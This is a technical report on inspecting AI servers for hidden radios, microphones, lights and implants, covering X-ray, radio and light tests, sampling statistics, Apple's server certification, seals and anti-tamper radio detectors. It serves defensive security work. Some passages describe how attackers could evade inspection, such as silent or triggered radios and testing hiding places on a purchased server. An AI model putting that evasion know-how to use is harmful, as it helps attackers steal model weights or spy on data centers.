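| Radios in inverters | Unknown | Limited; no models or numbers | Taking a sample apart |
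| Supermicro chips | Alleged tampering in manufacture | Weak; all the named companies deny it | X-ray against a known-good board |

### Which tests are worth doing?

The times below are rough estimates for one compute tray, for a team that already has the equipment and knows how to use it.

| Test | What it finds best | Time | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Parts in the normal design | Days for a new model, then minutes | None |
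| Radio certification records | Declared radios | Under an hour | None |
| Visual inspection | Added objects and visible chips | 1–4 hours | Little, unless cooling plates come off |
| X-ray | Changes under or inside components | Several hours | Usually little, but the boards have to come out |
| Electrical measurement | Extra parts that draw power from the board | 1–2 hours | None if the technician is careful |
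| Radio-emission test | Radios that transmit | A day or more | None |
| Light test | Lights that still work | Under an hour | None |
| Full teardown | Almost anything outside the chips themselves | Weeks | Destroys the tray |

### Parts lists and certification records

The best way to find forbidden parts inherited from an earlier design is to check the server's design against a list of them. The buyer asks for every board's bill of materials, searches it for radios, microphones, speakers and antennas, and looks up any chip whose function isn't obvious. Some ordinary-looking microcontrollers, such as the popular ESP32, have Wi-Fi and Bluetooth built in.

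The bill of materials has to include the contents of each module that the manufacturer buys from another company. A list for the NanoKVM could show the whole LicheeRV Nano board as a single line, without mentioning its microphone. The list also has to identify the exact version of the board, since two of the four versions have Wi-Fi. Buyers may have trouble getting this much detail for an NVIDIA tray, because NVIDIA controls most of the lists.

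A parts list can't reveal anything that somebody added without recording it. The buyer needs to look at real hardware for that.

A buyer can also check certification records at little cost. In the United States, a product that transmits radio signals on purpose normally needs certification and carries an FCC identification number. Anyone can look up the number in a public database, where the files often include test reports and photographs of the inside. If a technician finds such a number on a module in a supposedly radio-free server, the module contains a radio, and the photographs can help identify it.

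But the absence of a record is very weak evidence that a server has no hidden radio. An ordinary server without a radio doesn't need this kind of certification, and someone hiding a radio in one won't apply for it. The records are also only as reliable as the laboratories that do the testing. Telecompaper's *FCC bars Chinese test lab from delivering US certification testing* reports that the FCC moved to stop recognizing a laboratory in Dongguan after investigators forced an admission about its submissions.

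### Looking inside

A technician can find a smartphone-sized tracker by opening the tray and looking for anything that doesn't match a reference photograph, such as loose batteries, antennas, extra cables or fresh glue. A good inspection also covers the packaging, the underside of each board and the empty spaces around power supplies.

A camera can easily record small chips that a person might miss. If each pixel covers 0.1 millimeters, the NanoKVM's microphone would appear as 20 by 10 pixels. A photo of a 50 by 40 centimeter board at this resolution would need 20 million pixels, which an ordinary camera can provide.

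Comparing thousands of components is the difficult part, so it makes sense to let software do it. Electronics factories already photograph finished boards and use software to find missing or misplaced parts. A buyer could use the same method to find extra parts.

False alarms limit how well this works. Manufacturers often change suppliers for small components, so two boards of the same model can look slightly different even when neither has a hidden part. Suppose a board has 5,000 parts, and the software wrongly flags one normal part in a thousand. Each board would have five false alarms on average, and over 99% of boards would have at least one. To get false alarms on only one board in ten, the software could wrongly flag no more than one normal part in 47,000, assuming the errors are independent.

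Most research on automated board inspection is about finding manufacturing defects, such as missing parts and short circuits. A high detection rate for these defects is a poor guide to how often the same software would notice an implant designed to look like a normal part. A buyer can get a meaningful figure by having a technician add several different parts to test boards and measuring how many the system finds.

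Neither a camera nor a technician can see under a cooling plate or inside a connector or chip package. Removing the plates takes time, and reassembling them badly can cause a leak or overheating.

### X-rays and known-good samples

An X-ray image can show what is under a component and inside its package. Inspectors compare the image with one of a known-good sample and investigate any difference. According to MIRI, this is established practice for detecting counterfeit electronics, under the industry standard SAE AS6171.

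The number of images depends on how much detail the buyer wants. If each pixel covers 0.02 millimeters and the detector is 3,000 pixels wide and high, one image covers a square 6 centimeters on each side. A 50-by-40-centimeter board would need 63 images. At ten seconds each, they would take just over ten minutes, but removing the board, positioning it and studying the images would take far longer. A three-dimensional scan separates the layers of the board better but takes even longer. Thick copper cooling plates block much of the radiation, so the technician should remove them first. High doses can also damage memory chips, so the buyer should ask the manufacturer for a limit.

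X-rays work well for finding an extra chip buried in a board or electronics hidden inside a connector. They can't reliably reveal a change to the circuits inside a chip, because the altered chip could have the same outline and connections as a normal one. This may matter less for a radio, which also needs an antenna, though a short wire or an existing strip of copper can serve as one at close range.

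The comparison also depends on somebody having identified every part on the known-good sample. Every NanoKVM of the affected models had the microphone, so X-rays of two units would have matched. X-rays of two servers would also match if an attacker had tampered with the design or the whole production run.

The most thorough check is to take one tray apart completely. At the earlier estimate of about $222,000 per tray, this is expensive for one machine but reasonable if the tray serves as a reference for a large order. MIRI suggests destroying only selected components, because some of the best hiding places are in parts that are cheap to replace. A power supply or a network card would be a sensible choice. MIRI is unsure whether even a full teardown would favor the inspector over the most capable attackers, but expects it would deter many of them.

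MIRI notes that an optical fiber, though it doesn't look like a sensor, can act as a microphone if equipment at one end measures how vibrations disturb the light inside it. Commercial equipment can record vibrations this way up to 50,000 times a second, well beyond the range of human hearing. An attacker would need special equipment on the fiber, so a buyer should check what each optical cable connects to as well as the tray itself.

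### Electrical measurements

An extra chip that takes power from the board slightly changes the board's electrical behavior. Measuring the current is the simplest test, but it works badly on a running server. A GB200 tray can use around 6,000 watts, and a radio that uses 1 watt would add less than 0.02%. Normal changes in the tray's workload would hide it.

The test works better with the main processors off and only the BMC running. If the tray used 50 watts in that state, the radio would add 2%. But a small microphone may use about a thousandth of a watt, or 0.002% of the total, which is still too little to notice.

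A more sensitive method is to switch off the tray, send a weak signal into the board's power lines at many frequencies and measure what comes back. Each component affects the returned signal, so an extra chip can make it differ from the known-good sample's. Normal differences between components also affect it, so the tester has to measure several good boards to learn how much variation to expect.

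None of these measurements would detect a tracker with its own battery and no connection to the board. They are most useful for finding an implant that an X-ray might miss because it looks like a normal component.

### Radio tests

The Federal Highway Administration advised operators to scan inverters with spectrum analysis, which measures how much radio energy a device gives off at each frequency. For a server, this works best in a shielded chamber, which keeps out signals from phones and Wi-Fi routers. A tester puts the tray inside, places antennas around it and compares its emissions with those of a known-good tray.

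The test should start with only the BMC running. With the main processors running, the tray gives off a lot of radio noise and the chamber has to remove several kilowatts of heat. The BMC-only state is also worth testing because a hidden radio that works when the server is off is more useful to an attacker. The tester can then start the main processors and repeat the measurement.

The main problem is a radio that stays silent during the test. If a tracker transmits for ten seconds once a day, a one-hour test has about a 4% chance of catching it. The tester would have to listen for a full day to be sure of detecting a transmission, and another device could stay silent for weeks.

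The shielding can also keep a cellular radio silent, because such a radio normally listens for a base station before it transmits, and there are none inside the chamber. The tester should put a small test base station in the chamber and see whether anything tries to connect. A Wi-Fi access point can be used the same way to find hidden Wi-Fi devices. Neither test will detect a radio that transmits only after receiving a secret signal, or one that never transmits.

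The best-known bug that an ordinary emission test would miss was in the US embassy in Moscow. Silicon Chip describes a carved wooden seal, a gift from the Soviet Union, that hid a device with no battery or electronic components. The device emitted nothing until somebody outside aimed a 330-megahertz radio signal at it. It reflected that signal, and sound in the room changed the reflection by moving a thin metal membrane. The device operated from 1945 until the Americans found it by accident in 1952.

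To find a similar device in a server, a tester would have to send in radio signals and look for an unusual reflection. Professional bug hunters have a tool that does this by detecting semiconductors, but a server is full of them, so the tool would react to almost everything in the tray. It also wouldn't have detected the embassy bug, which contained no semiconductors. The same kind of outside signal can turn ordinary board components into a receiver, so a server may still be able to receive signals even if the tester finds no radio.

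Public research offers little help with these choices. In *Spy vs. Spy*, Valeros and Garcia planted microphone bugs on themselves and tried to detect them, because most of what they knew about the subject came from films. A microphone without a transmitter is even harder to detect because it gives off almost no radio signal. To find one, a buyer has to rely on the parts list, photographs and X-rays.

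### A light test

Checking for lights is much easier. A technician films the tray from the front and back in a dark room while it starts up, reads from and writes to its drives, sends network traffic and reports a fault. The technician should also turn on the locator light and any other light that the BMC can control. The camera should detect infrared, which people can't see and many phone cameras partly filter out. A fast light sensor can pick up flicker that the camera misses.

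This test can miss a light that comes on only in an untested situation, such as a rare power-supply fault. The buyer can reduce this risk by comparing the film with the list of lights in the service manual. If the manufacturer has left off the lights or their resistors, a photograph of the board is better evidence than repeated tests in the dark.

### Why software can't prove that a part is missing

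Administrators can list a server's parts in seconds through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. The BMC returns an inventory of processors, memory, drives, network cards and sensors. It gets this information from the parts themselves, from small on-board memory chips that store model and serial numbers, and from its own settings.

This would catch some unwanted parts. Dell's Quick Sync 2 radio, for instance, works with the BMC and would probably show up. But a battery-powered tracker in the case isn't connected to anything, so the BMC can't detect it. A microphone wired to one of the BMC's analog inputs would show up only as a voltage, if the firmware read that input at all. A compromised BMC could also leave a part off the list.

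Attestation is a signed report by a device of its identity and the firmware it runs. It can expose a device that gives a false answer, but not one that gives no answer. Many newer devices use a protocol called SPDM for this. The server sends the device a random number, and the device signs it with a key that only it should have. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't replay an old answer. The device can also sign measurements of its firmware, which the server compares with the values it expects.

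A valid attestation response is good evidence that a component such as a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but it provides no information about a radio two centimeters away on the same board. The buyer can only query devices they know about, so a hidden device doesn't have to forge a response.

A platform certificate goes further by covering the whole computer. The manufacturer signs a list of the main components and ties it to a security chip in the machine. When the computer arrives, the buyer's software makes a new list and compares the two. NIST demonstrated this on commercial computers in its practice guide SP 1800-34, and the National Security Agency's guidance on acceptance testing also uses platform certificates.

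This is a good way to detect a swapped drive or an unexpected network card. But the new list contains only parts that the software can detect. It would still match the certificate if somebody glued a tracker inside the tray during shipping, or if the factory fitted a microphone and left it out of the original list.

These checks can't replace opening the server, but a buyer should still run them, because they cost almost nothing and swapping a genuine part for a malicious copy is a serious threat.

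### What the SL5 draft asks for

Thiergart and colleagues want organizations to physically inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as "radiographic examination, material analysis, and electrical testing" (control SR-10). This wording appears only in SR-10, although MIRI also attributes it to control SR-5(2).

The tests described here belong under SR-10, but that control has two gaps. It doesn't specify which components are critical, so a company could X-ray its GPUs and ignore the management card or the power supplies. NIST also wrote it to detect tampering, and nobody tampered with the NanoKVM. An inspector who followed the control literally could find the NanoKVM's microphone, confirm that it was part of the original design and approve the device.

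SR-5(2) covers assessing new equipment before a company accepts it. NIST's explanation of the control mentions visual and X-ray inspection, but the SL5 draft's guidance is much narrower. It calls for organizations to assess a sample of AI accelerators and confirm that three security features work: memory isolation keeps the host computer out, attestation produces valid proofs, and the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. A tray with a cellular radio next to the GPU could pass all three checks.

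The draft could fix this by adding a sentence to SR-5(2) that requires the sample to contain none of the parts the purchase contract forbids. That would cover inherited parts as well as implants. The requirement should apply to whole trays and not just accelerators, because a radio is more likely to be on a cheap board that nobody thought about.

### How much confidence can the tests give together?

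Suppose a visual inspection finds 80% of hidden radios, an X-ray finds 90% and a radio test finds 50%. If the tests were independent, all three would miss only 1% of the radios. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI servers.

The assumption that the tests fail independently is a bigger problem than the percentages. An attacker skilled enough to build a radio into a connector will probably also keep it silent for the first few weeks, so a radio that escapes one test is more likely to escape the next. The true chance of missing a hidden device could therefore be far above 1% for a capable attacker, and far below 1% for a leftover microphone or a crude tracker.

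A buyer can sensibly start with the parts list and the certification records, then open the tray, photograph it and run the light test. These checks take about a day once the parts list is ready, and would probably have found the NanoKVM's microphone and the larger trackers. For a machine that will hold model weights, the buyer should add an X-ray and a radio test with a base station in the chamber. A full teardown makes sense for the first tray of each new model, because every later comparison depends on it.

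## How could tens of thousands of servers be checked, and kept unchanged?

A company with 50,000 servers needs to inspect only about 300 to catch a factory that fitted the wrong part to one server in a hundred, but it has to inspect nearly all of them to find a single altered server. Photographing every compute tray is affordable and would take about a week with ten camera stations. Keeping the trays unchanged afterwards is harder, because technicians replace parts every day.

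### How large does a random sample have to be?

Suppose a fraction p of the servers has a forbidden part. A server picked at random is fine with probability 1 − p, and n servers picked at random are all fine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad server is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong server, inspectors need to check at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) servers chosen at random, where p is the fraction that are wrong. This is roughly 3 divided by p, and comes to 299 inspections if 1% of the servers are wrong and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

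The formula allows the same server to be picked more than once. This makes little difference when the sample is a small part of the fleet, but for one altered server in 50,000 the formula gives about 150,000 inspections, three times the number of servers. An inspector who never repeats a server has an n/50,000 chance of finding the altered one in n inspections, and so needs 47,500 inspections for a 95% chance.

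| Bad servers among 50,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 2,500 (5%) | 59 |
| 500 (1%) | 299 |
| 50 (0.1%) | 2,995 |
| 10 | About 12,900, without repeats |
| 1 | 47,500, without repeats |

Sampling is therefore a good way to catch manufacturing mistakes. The microphone in the NanoKVM was in every unit of the affected models, so one careful inspection would have found it. If a factory fits a buzzer to one batch of 500 boards, 299 inspections will probably find it. But 299 inspections have only a 0.6% chance of finding a single implant that an intelligence service put in one server.

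A clean result also doesn't rule out hundreds of bad servers. A fleet with 400 of them would pass a 299-server inspection about 9% of the time.

MIRI gives the same formula in its study of monitored data centers, but assumes that every inspection finds a flaw if there is one. If inspectors recognize the forbidden part only half the time, they need 598 inspections instead of 299, and if they can't recognize it at all, no sample is large enough.

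If a thorough visual inspection takes four hours per tray, inspecting 299 trays would take about 1,200 hours, and inspecting 2,995 would take about 12,000 hours, or six years of one person's work. Completely taking apart 299 trays would destroy about $66 million of hardware, so a buyer would take apart only a few.

The buyer should wait until after delivery to choose which servers to open, because a supplier who knows the choice in advance can make sure those servers are clean. To learn about each production batch, the buyer should also sample each one separately. Thiergart and colleagues say buyers should assess a sample of accelerators but don't give its size. Their draft reproduces NIST's explanation of the inspection control SR-10, which lists reasons for an extra inspection, including new packaging, changed specifications and a different factory.

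### Does the threat of a random inspection deter attackers?

An inspection that would probably miss an implant can still deter someone from planting it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain.

MIRI relies on this reasoning for countries that have signed an AI agreement. Inspectors need only one discovery to catch a cheater, the reverse of ordinary computer security, where an attacker needs only one success. Inspectors can make cheating riskier by arriving unannounced and by taking some hardware away, which leaves the cheater to guess what a laboratory with plenty of time might find.

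Random inspection works best when cheating requires altering many servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Suppose a country that wants to use 4,000 GPUs secretly must hide a transmitter in each of the 1,000 trays that hold them. At a site with 50,000 trays, that is 2% of the total, so inspecting 149 trays at random gives a 95% chance of finding a transmitter. If one transmitter per rack is enough, the country has to alter only 56 trays, and inspectors must check about 2,600 for the same chance of finding one.

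There are good reasons to doubt that this would deter a capable state. MIRI itself isn't sure that inspectors would recognize the best-hidden implants. A country can also buy the same model of server, hide devices in it, have its own experts search for them, and then use only the hiding places they missed. An official inspection is then much less likely to succeed than the formula implies.

Responding to a discovery would also be difficult. A country caught with a microphone in a server could say it was left over from a reused board, and sometimes that would be true. Getting caught would have few consequences if inspectors accepted the excuse, but honest mistakes could wreck the agreement if they treated every leftover part as a violation.

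Treaty inspectors wouldn't have to rely on hardware checks alone. Baker and colleagues also discuss whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, all of which could reveal a large secret project. They expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until research on those methods has advanced considerably.

Random inspections are less useful to an AI company guarding its own weights than to a treaty inspector, because a thief may need only one server for a short time. If the company inspects 1,000 random servers every month, an implant in one server has a 2% chance of being discovered in the first month and about a 22% chance within a year. That is a serious risk for a country running a secret project for years, but a thief who wants an encryption key could get it within the first minute. Discovery may also do the thief little harm, since the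 company would have trouble proving who planted the device.

The company has much better access than a treaty inspector. It owns the servers, so it can open any of them at any time without negotiating over what its inspectors may see. It can therefore check every server before use.

### Apple's checks on every server

Apple already checks and seals its own AI servers, which handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them during manufacture. Apple then seals the server and activates a tamper switch.

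When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams compare data about it from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. If the server passes, Apple issues a certificate for the keys in its security chip. Customers' devices send data only to servers with a valid certificate.

An AI company could copy that last step by releasing its model's decryption keys only to trays with a certificate. Staff in a hurry would then have no reason to install an uninspected tray, because it would be useless for the sensitive work.

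Apple commissioned the accounting firm EY to audit the process, and EY (2026) concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. One session for issuing certificates can cover thousands of servers, so software carries out most of the steps. Every server must pass five checks, and people from three separate Apple teams must take part.

The audit is good evidence that Apple can run such a process at scale. It is weaker evidence that the process would find a hidden radio, because the audit examined whether the controls worked and didn't measure how often the images reveal an implant. It also didn't test physical security at the three outside companies whose buildings house some of the servers.

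Apple acknowledges that smaller, more sophisticated attacks might avoid detection. It therefore also prevents the system from sending a particular customer's requests to a particular server, so an attacker who has altered a few servers can't choose whose data those servers receive. Apple calls this target diffusion.

Choosing servers at random is less useful for protecting model weights, because a thief doesn't care which server they come from, but it could help protect keys. If a company randomly picks 20 of 50,000 delivered servers to hold its most valuable keys, one altered server has a 0.04% chance of being among them. Twenty servers are also few enough for the company to X-ray them all.

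Apple's task is easier than an ordinary buyer's because it designs these servers and their main chip. In 2026 it extended the system to Google's data centers and NVIDIA GPUs, where it has less control. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the hardware in that part of the fleet. Apple can add entries, but nobody can change or delete old ones undetected. For components that could leak user data, software checks also rely on security chips or features from at least two independent vendors.

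According to InfoQ (2026), the ledger tracks every physical component without relying on Google's attestation, and no other cloud customer keeps such records. A ledger can reveal that somebody swapped a recorded part, but not that somebody added an unrecorded one. Apple's announcement doesn't mention imaging for these servers.

### How long would it take to photograph 50,000 trays?

If an automated camera station takes two minutes per tray, 50,000 trays take 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 hours. Ten stations running day and night would finish in a week. Since a large order arrives over several months, the buyer could use fewer. If the trays arrived evenly over six months of five-day weeks, about 385 would come each working day, and two stations could photograph them in one eight-hour shift.

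Two minutes is realistic only if the tray is already open and nothing covers the boards. The best place for the station is therefore in the factory, before workers attach the cooling plates and close the case. Apple also takes its images before sealing. The buyer should own the camera and software and have its own observer there, because a dishonest factory could photograph one board and ship another. Each image also needs the board's serial number, so that data center staff can confirm they received the same board.

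False alarms could take up more time than the photography. If the software wrongly flags 0.5% of trays, technicians have to inspect 250 by hand. At four hours each, that is another 1,000 hours.

| Share of normal trays flagged | Trays to inspect by hand | Hours at four per tray |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 20,000 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.5% per tray is optimistic, because on a tray with 5,000 parts the software could wrongly flag only about one normal part in a million. To achieve that, it would probably have to look only for missing parts, extra parts and anything on the forbidden list. This would catch leftover microphones, buzzers and lights, but not an implant that looks like an ordinary component.

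Almost all the flagged trays would also be harmless. Suppose five of the 50,000 have a visible implant and the software flags four of them along with 250 normal trays. Technicians would open more than 60 normal trays for each tray with an implant, and after a few weeks they might stop looking carefully. The company can guard against this by occasionally sending through a test tray with an added part and checking whether the technicians find it.

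The most practical plan is to photograph every tray, open a random sample of a few hundred and X-ray the machines that hold the most important keys. Checking only the Weight Enclaves wouldn't save the company much work, because Thiergart and colleagues put all training of protected models inside them. If the company is training a very large model, the enclaves could contain most of its servers.

### Sealed cases

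Once someone has opened a clean server, it can no longer be assumed clean. The simplest protection is a numbered seal across the lid, which shows whether someone has opened the case, but only if somebody checks it. A tamper switch can raise an alarm immediately. The switch should report to a small circuit separate from the BMC, because an intruder who controls the BMC could delete the alarm. That circuit should have its own battery, because an intruder at the rack could unplug the tray before opening it.

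*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design, in which each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would wipe the secret keys on both chips. It would also permanently disable the AI chip if the owner had chosen that option.

Wiping keys is reasonable because the company can inspect the tray again and issue new keys. Disabling the chip is much riskier. If false alarms destroyed 0.1% of 50,000 trays each year, the company would lose 50 trays, worth about $11 million in total. The enclosure also protects only the AI chip and the parts sealed in with it, but an unwanted radio or light is more likely to be elsewhere in the tray.

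Nobody sells a finished tamper-proof enclosure for whole AI servers, and Baker and colleagues list such enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture. Petrie and Aarne suggest a more modest project to adapt existing seals, locks and cameras, which would take one to three years and 2 to 10 person-years of work. They want the team to begin by studying how data centers maintain their machines, and to consider access rules that stop an intruder from passing off tampering as a repair.

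### Repairs, spare parts and updates

At 30 to 80 repair visits a day, technicians would work on the fleet about 11,000 to 29,000 times a year. If they fit a wrong part on one visit in a thousand, 11 to 29 trays a year would get back a light or a radio that the company paid to remove. Finding one of 29 such trays by random sampling would take about 4,900 inspections, so checking each repair when it happens is far better.

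The check can be quick. Photographing 80 trays a day at two minutes each takes less than three hours of station time, plus the time to open them. Many repairs don't require opening the tray, and for those a technician only needs to check the new part.

The SL5 draft bans cameras in Red Zones, with no exception for inspection. Either the company would have to put the inspection station just outside the zone and move trays there without their drives, or the Task Force would have to add an exception for a wired camera that only inspectors can use.

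Replacing a drive, network card or power supply with a standard one puts indicator lights back in the server, and a replacement control panel for a Dell server could include the Quick Sync 2 radio.

The company should inspect spares before they enter the secure area and keep them in a locked store. Buying most spares with the original order helps, because they come from the same batches and can go through the same checks. An urgent replacement ordered later is a better target for an attacker, who may be able to find out where it is going.

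*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count AI chips by their unique identifiers and jointly monitor the entrances used to move equipment in and out, to prevent the theft or diversion of chips. A company could use the same arrangement for spare parts. If every part comes through one entrance, staff there can check it against the list of approved parts.

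Each tray also needs a custody record with its serial number, reference images, seal numbers, and the date and purpose of every opening. Two people should sign each entry. The SL5 draft already requires two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, and it requires an escort and an activity log for outside technicians. An append-only ledger like Apple's would stop a dishonest employee from secretly rewriting the record, though two people could still agree to make a false entry.

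Firmware updates can undo a change without anyone touching the server. An update might reset the BIOS to its defaults and turn a Wi-Fi chip back on, or restore a light's entry that an engineer had deleted from the BMC's device tree. NIST warns in its explanation of control SA-11 that software and firmware upgrades may weaken existing controls.

If the company has disabled parts without removing them, it can test each update on one tray, with a light sensor and a radio antenna nearby, before installing it on the rest. One tray can represent thousands because they all run the same firmware, which attestation can confirm. The company also has to compare the stored settings on every tray, since these can differ even when the firmware is identical.

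### Can a radio inside the case detect tampering?

One promising tamper detector uses a radio inside the server. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) put two antennas inside a server's metal case. One antenna sends a signal, and the other receives it after it has bounced off the walls, boards and cables. Any change inside the case alters the reflections, so the received signal works like a fingerprint of the server's contents.

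The system first records a reference measurement. Later it compares the strength of the signal at each frequency, a, with the reference strength, b:

d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

The result is 0 if the two are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. For example, a signal that has doubled in strength gives 0.2. The system averages d over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

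The team tested this for ten days on a running Dell server while its workload varied. A robot pushed a 1-millimeter-thick needle 40 millimeters into the case through small holes in the lid. With laboratory equipment and a threshold that produced no false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108.

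These results are impressive because a needle is much smaller than most things an intruder would add. But the 117 positions were all in the part of the case that the antennas covered well. The holes allowed 170, and the team left out nearly all the others because coverage there was poor. The method is also weak close to the walls, and Staat and colleagues expect it to miss tampering on the underside of the main board.

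Ten days on one server is also a very short test for a fleet. Even if each detector gave only one false alarm every ten years, 50,000 of them would give about 14 a day. The researchers also didn't test the detector in the cold, humidity and vibration of shipping.

Repairs also limit the method, because a new drive changes the reflections and the company has to record a new reference after each repair. If a technician added an implant during the repair, the new reference would include it. The detector can protect a tray between repairs, but somebody still has to inspect the tray before the new reference is recorded.

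In a follow-up study, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025) address some of the other weaknesses. They consider an attacker who sends a false signal to make the case look undisturbed. To counter this, they use a panel of 64 small reflectors that the system can switch between two states. The attacker doesn't know the current setting, so can't predict what the signal should look like.

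The original detector uses a very wide frequency band, which could break radio regulations. The follow-up tried a much narrower band, on a desktop PC and with a thinner needle. With a band 7 gigahertz wide, the detector missed none of 250 needle positions. With a 20-megahertz band, it missed 77% in one test. In another test at the same frequency, with 50 random settings of the reflectors, it missed between 36% and 70%. The team also found a way to look for good reflector settings without knowing where an attack will come, but a narrow band makes the detector much less sensitive to small changes.

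The bigger problem for a stripped server is that the detector adds back a radio, which the buyer wanted to remove. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices and makes no exception for security equipment. The radio could also leak data. The cheap chips in the 2021 experiment are ordinary communication radios, and the team ran them at 6.8 million bits per second. If the signal got out of the case and a receiver picked it up, malware controlling one chip could send a terabyte at that speed in about two weeks, compared with 63 years using a drive light.

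A custom detector could be safer. Its transmitter could be built to produce only a fixed pattern, with no data input, and a single wire could carry the alarm to a separate monitoring system. The detector would have no connection to the BMC. To verify that every detector worked this way, the company would have to inspect 50,000 radios instead of 50,000 cases.

For a site that follows the no-radio rule, seals and battery-powered case switches are a better choice than the radio detector. The detector is more useful during shipping, when the server holds no secrets and nobody can watch it. If further tests show that the detector can survive the journey without false alarms, it could travel with the tray, and staff could remove it on arrival, before the tray enters the Red Zone.
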